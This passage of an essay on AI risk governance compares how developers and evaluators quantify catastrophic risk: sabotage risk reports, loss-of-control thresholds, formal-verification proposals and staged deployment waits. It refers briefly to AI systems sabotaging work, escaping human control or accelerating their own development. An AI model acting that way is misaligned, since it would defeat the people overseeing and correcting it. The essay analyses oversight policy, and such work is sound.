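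That reason limits how long the claim can last. A safeguard may still work on the next model, but the next model is meant to overcome the current one's limited capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on the danger of AI systems taking over AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave an assessment window of about one month, so readers can at least tell when its evidence has expired.

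Risks graded in words are hard to add up. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the models in use that summer "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is part of a series that the company plans to update every three to six months, and according to The Next Web, the August edition gave a worse verdict. If "very low" means one in a thousand, twenty reports with that grade, issued every six months, allow a total risk of 2 per cent over ten years, compared with 0.002 per cent if it means one in a million. A reader can't tell which of these Anthropic considers acceptable.

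OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests and monitors their behaviour while staff use them, and adds protection against misuse after release. The 35-second figure measures how fast the company can react, not how often it will need to. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

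OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 bases its release rules on capability thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be released until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a "Critical" model needs such safeguards during development too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold, based on its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. The thresholds determine when staff must add safeguards, but "sufficiently" leaves open how much risk may remain and for how long.

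OpenAI's newer rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, do include a numerical threshold, but it measures severity. The framework covers risks such as loss of control, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it applies to foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property in a single incident. A thousand separate incidents of two million dollars each would do twice that damage, but none would reach the threshold. An operator running many copies of an agent would need to count the total damage as well.

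Better wording alone wouldn't solve this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and that nobody can confidently bound the risk of losing control even for the coming months, because AI systems might suddenly speed up their own development. Cotra, who works with METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence so that scientists can draw their own conclusions. For catastrophic risks, it seems right to publish the evidence before putting numbers on the risk, because a company that replaced "very low" with 0.1 per cent today would mostly be making a guess look more precise. Operators already have the data to make better estimates for double charges and lost files.

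### Proof or staged permission

Some researchers think that developers of powerful AI should offer quantified guarantees anyway, and should build systems that make them possible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can be about a probability, so the approach could in principle support a whole-run guarantee, a ceiling for a period or a lifetime budget. The approach is attractive because it relies on a proof instead of clean test runs, which can never cover an endless future.

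The world model is the most disputed part. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson points out that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols match it. To prove that an AI system's actions won't harm people, engineers would need to model human bodies and societies in great detail and measure their current state. Dickson doubts that anyone will manage this soon, even with help from AI. He adds that physical systems change, so engineers would have to inspect them constantly to back up the proof.

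Supporters can reply that a safety proof doesn't require an exact simulation. A model may leave many details uncertain as long as it never understates the danger, as Bengio's guardrail tries to ensure for estimates of harm. An engineer can show that a bridge will stand without predicting the traffic, by assuming the heaviest load that fits on it. This answers Dickson for systems with a known worst case, such as a storage system. The block on deleting the last copy of a file is a small example of what the programme aims for. For an agent that persuades people or does biological research, nobody knows the worst case, and a model cautious enough to be reliable would probably rule out nearly everything useful.

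Others prefer to give permission in stages without a numerical guarantee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that people can never reduce risks to precisely zero but can make them very small. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of development. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a legal minimum wait of ten days, which could later grow to 90. A developer would register a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. annawang argues that the wait should lengthen because more capable models have problems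 that take longer to appear, such as those involving long tasks or memory.

Staged permission can reduce harm even when nobody knows the risk. Suppose a new version of the agent service has a flaw that causes a double charge in one episode out of a thousand, and staff review the records once a day. At the full volume of 10,000 episodes a day, they can expect ten double charges before the first review. If the operator starts with 100 episodes a day, the first double charge comes after ten days on average, and staff will usually catch it before there is a second. Staged permission protects much less well against harm that is intolerable even once, and against an agent whose dangerous behaviour appears only at full scale.

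Stages also don't limit the total risk, because a developer can approve twenty versions in a row, each with a low risk, and never add the risks up. The process also depends on someone being willing to refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. But a company that can revise the conditions when it fails to meet them can still choose to stop but isn't obliged to. Operators who rely on stages can reduce these problems by setting the total risk they will accept before the first stage, and by giving the decision to stop to someone who doesn't profit from continuing.
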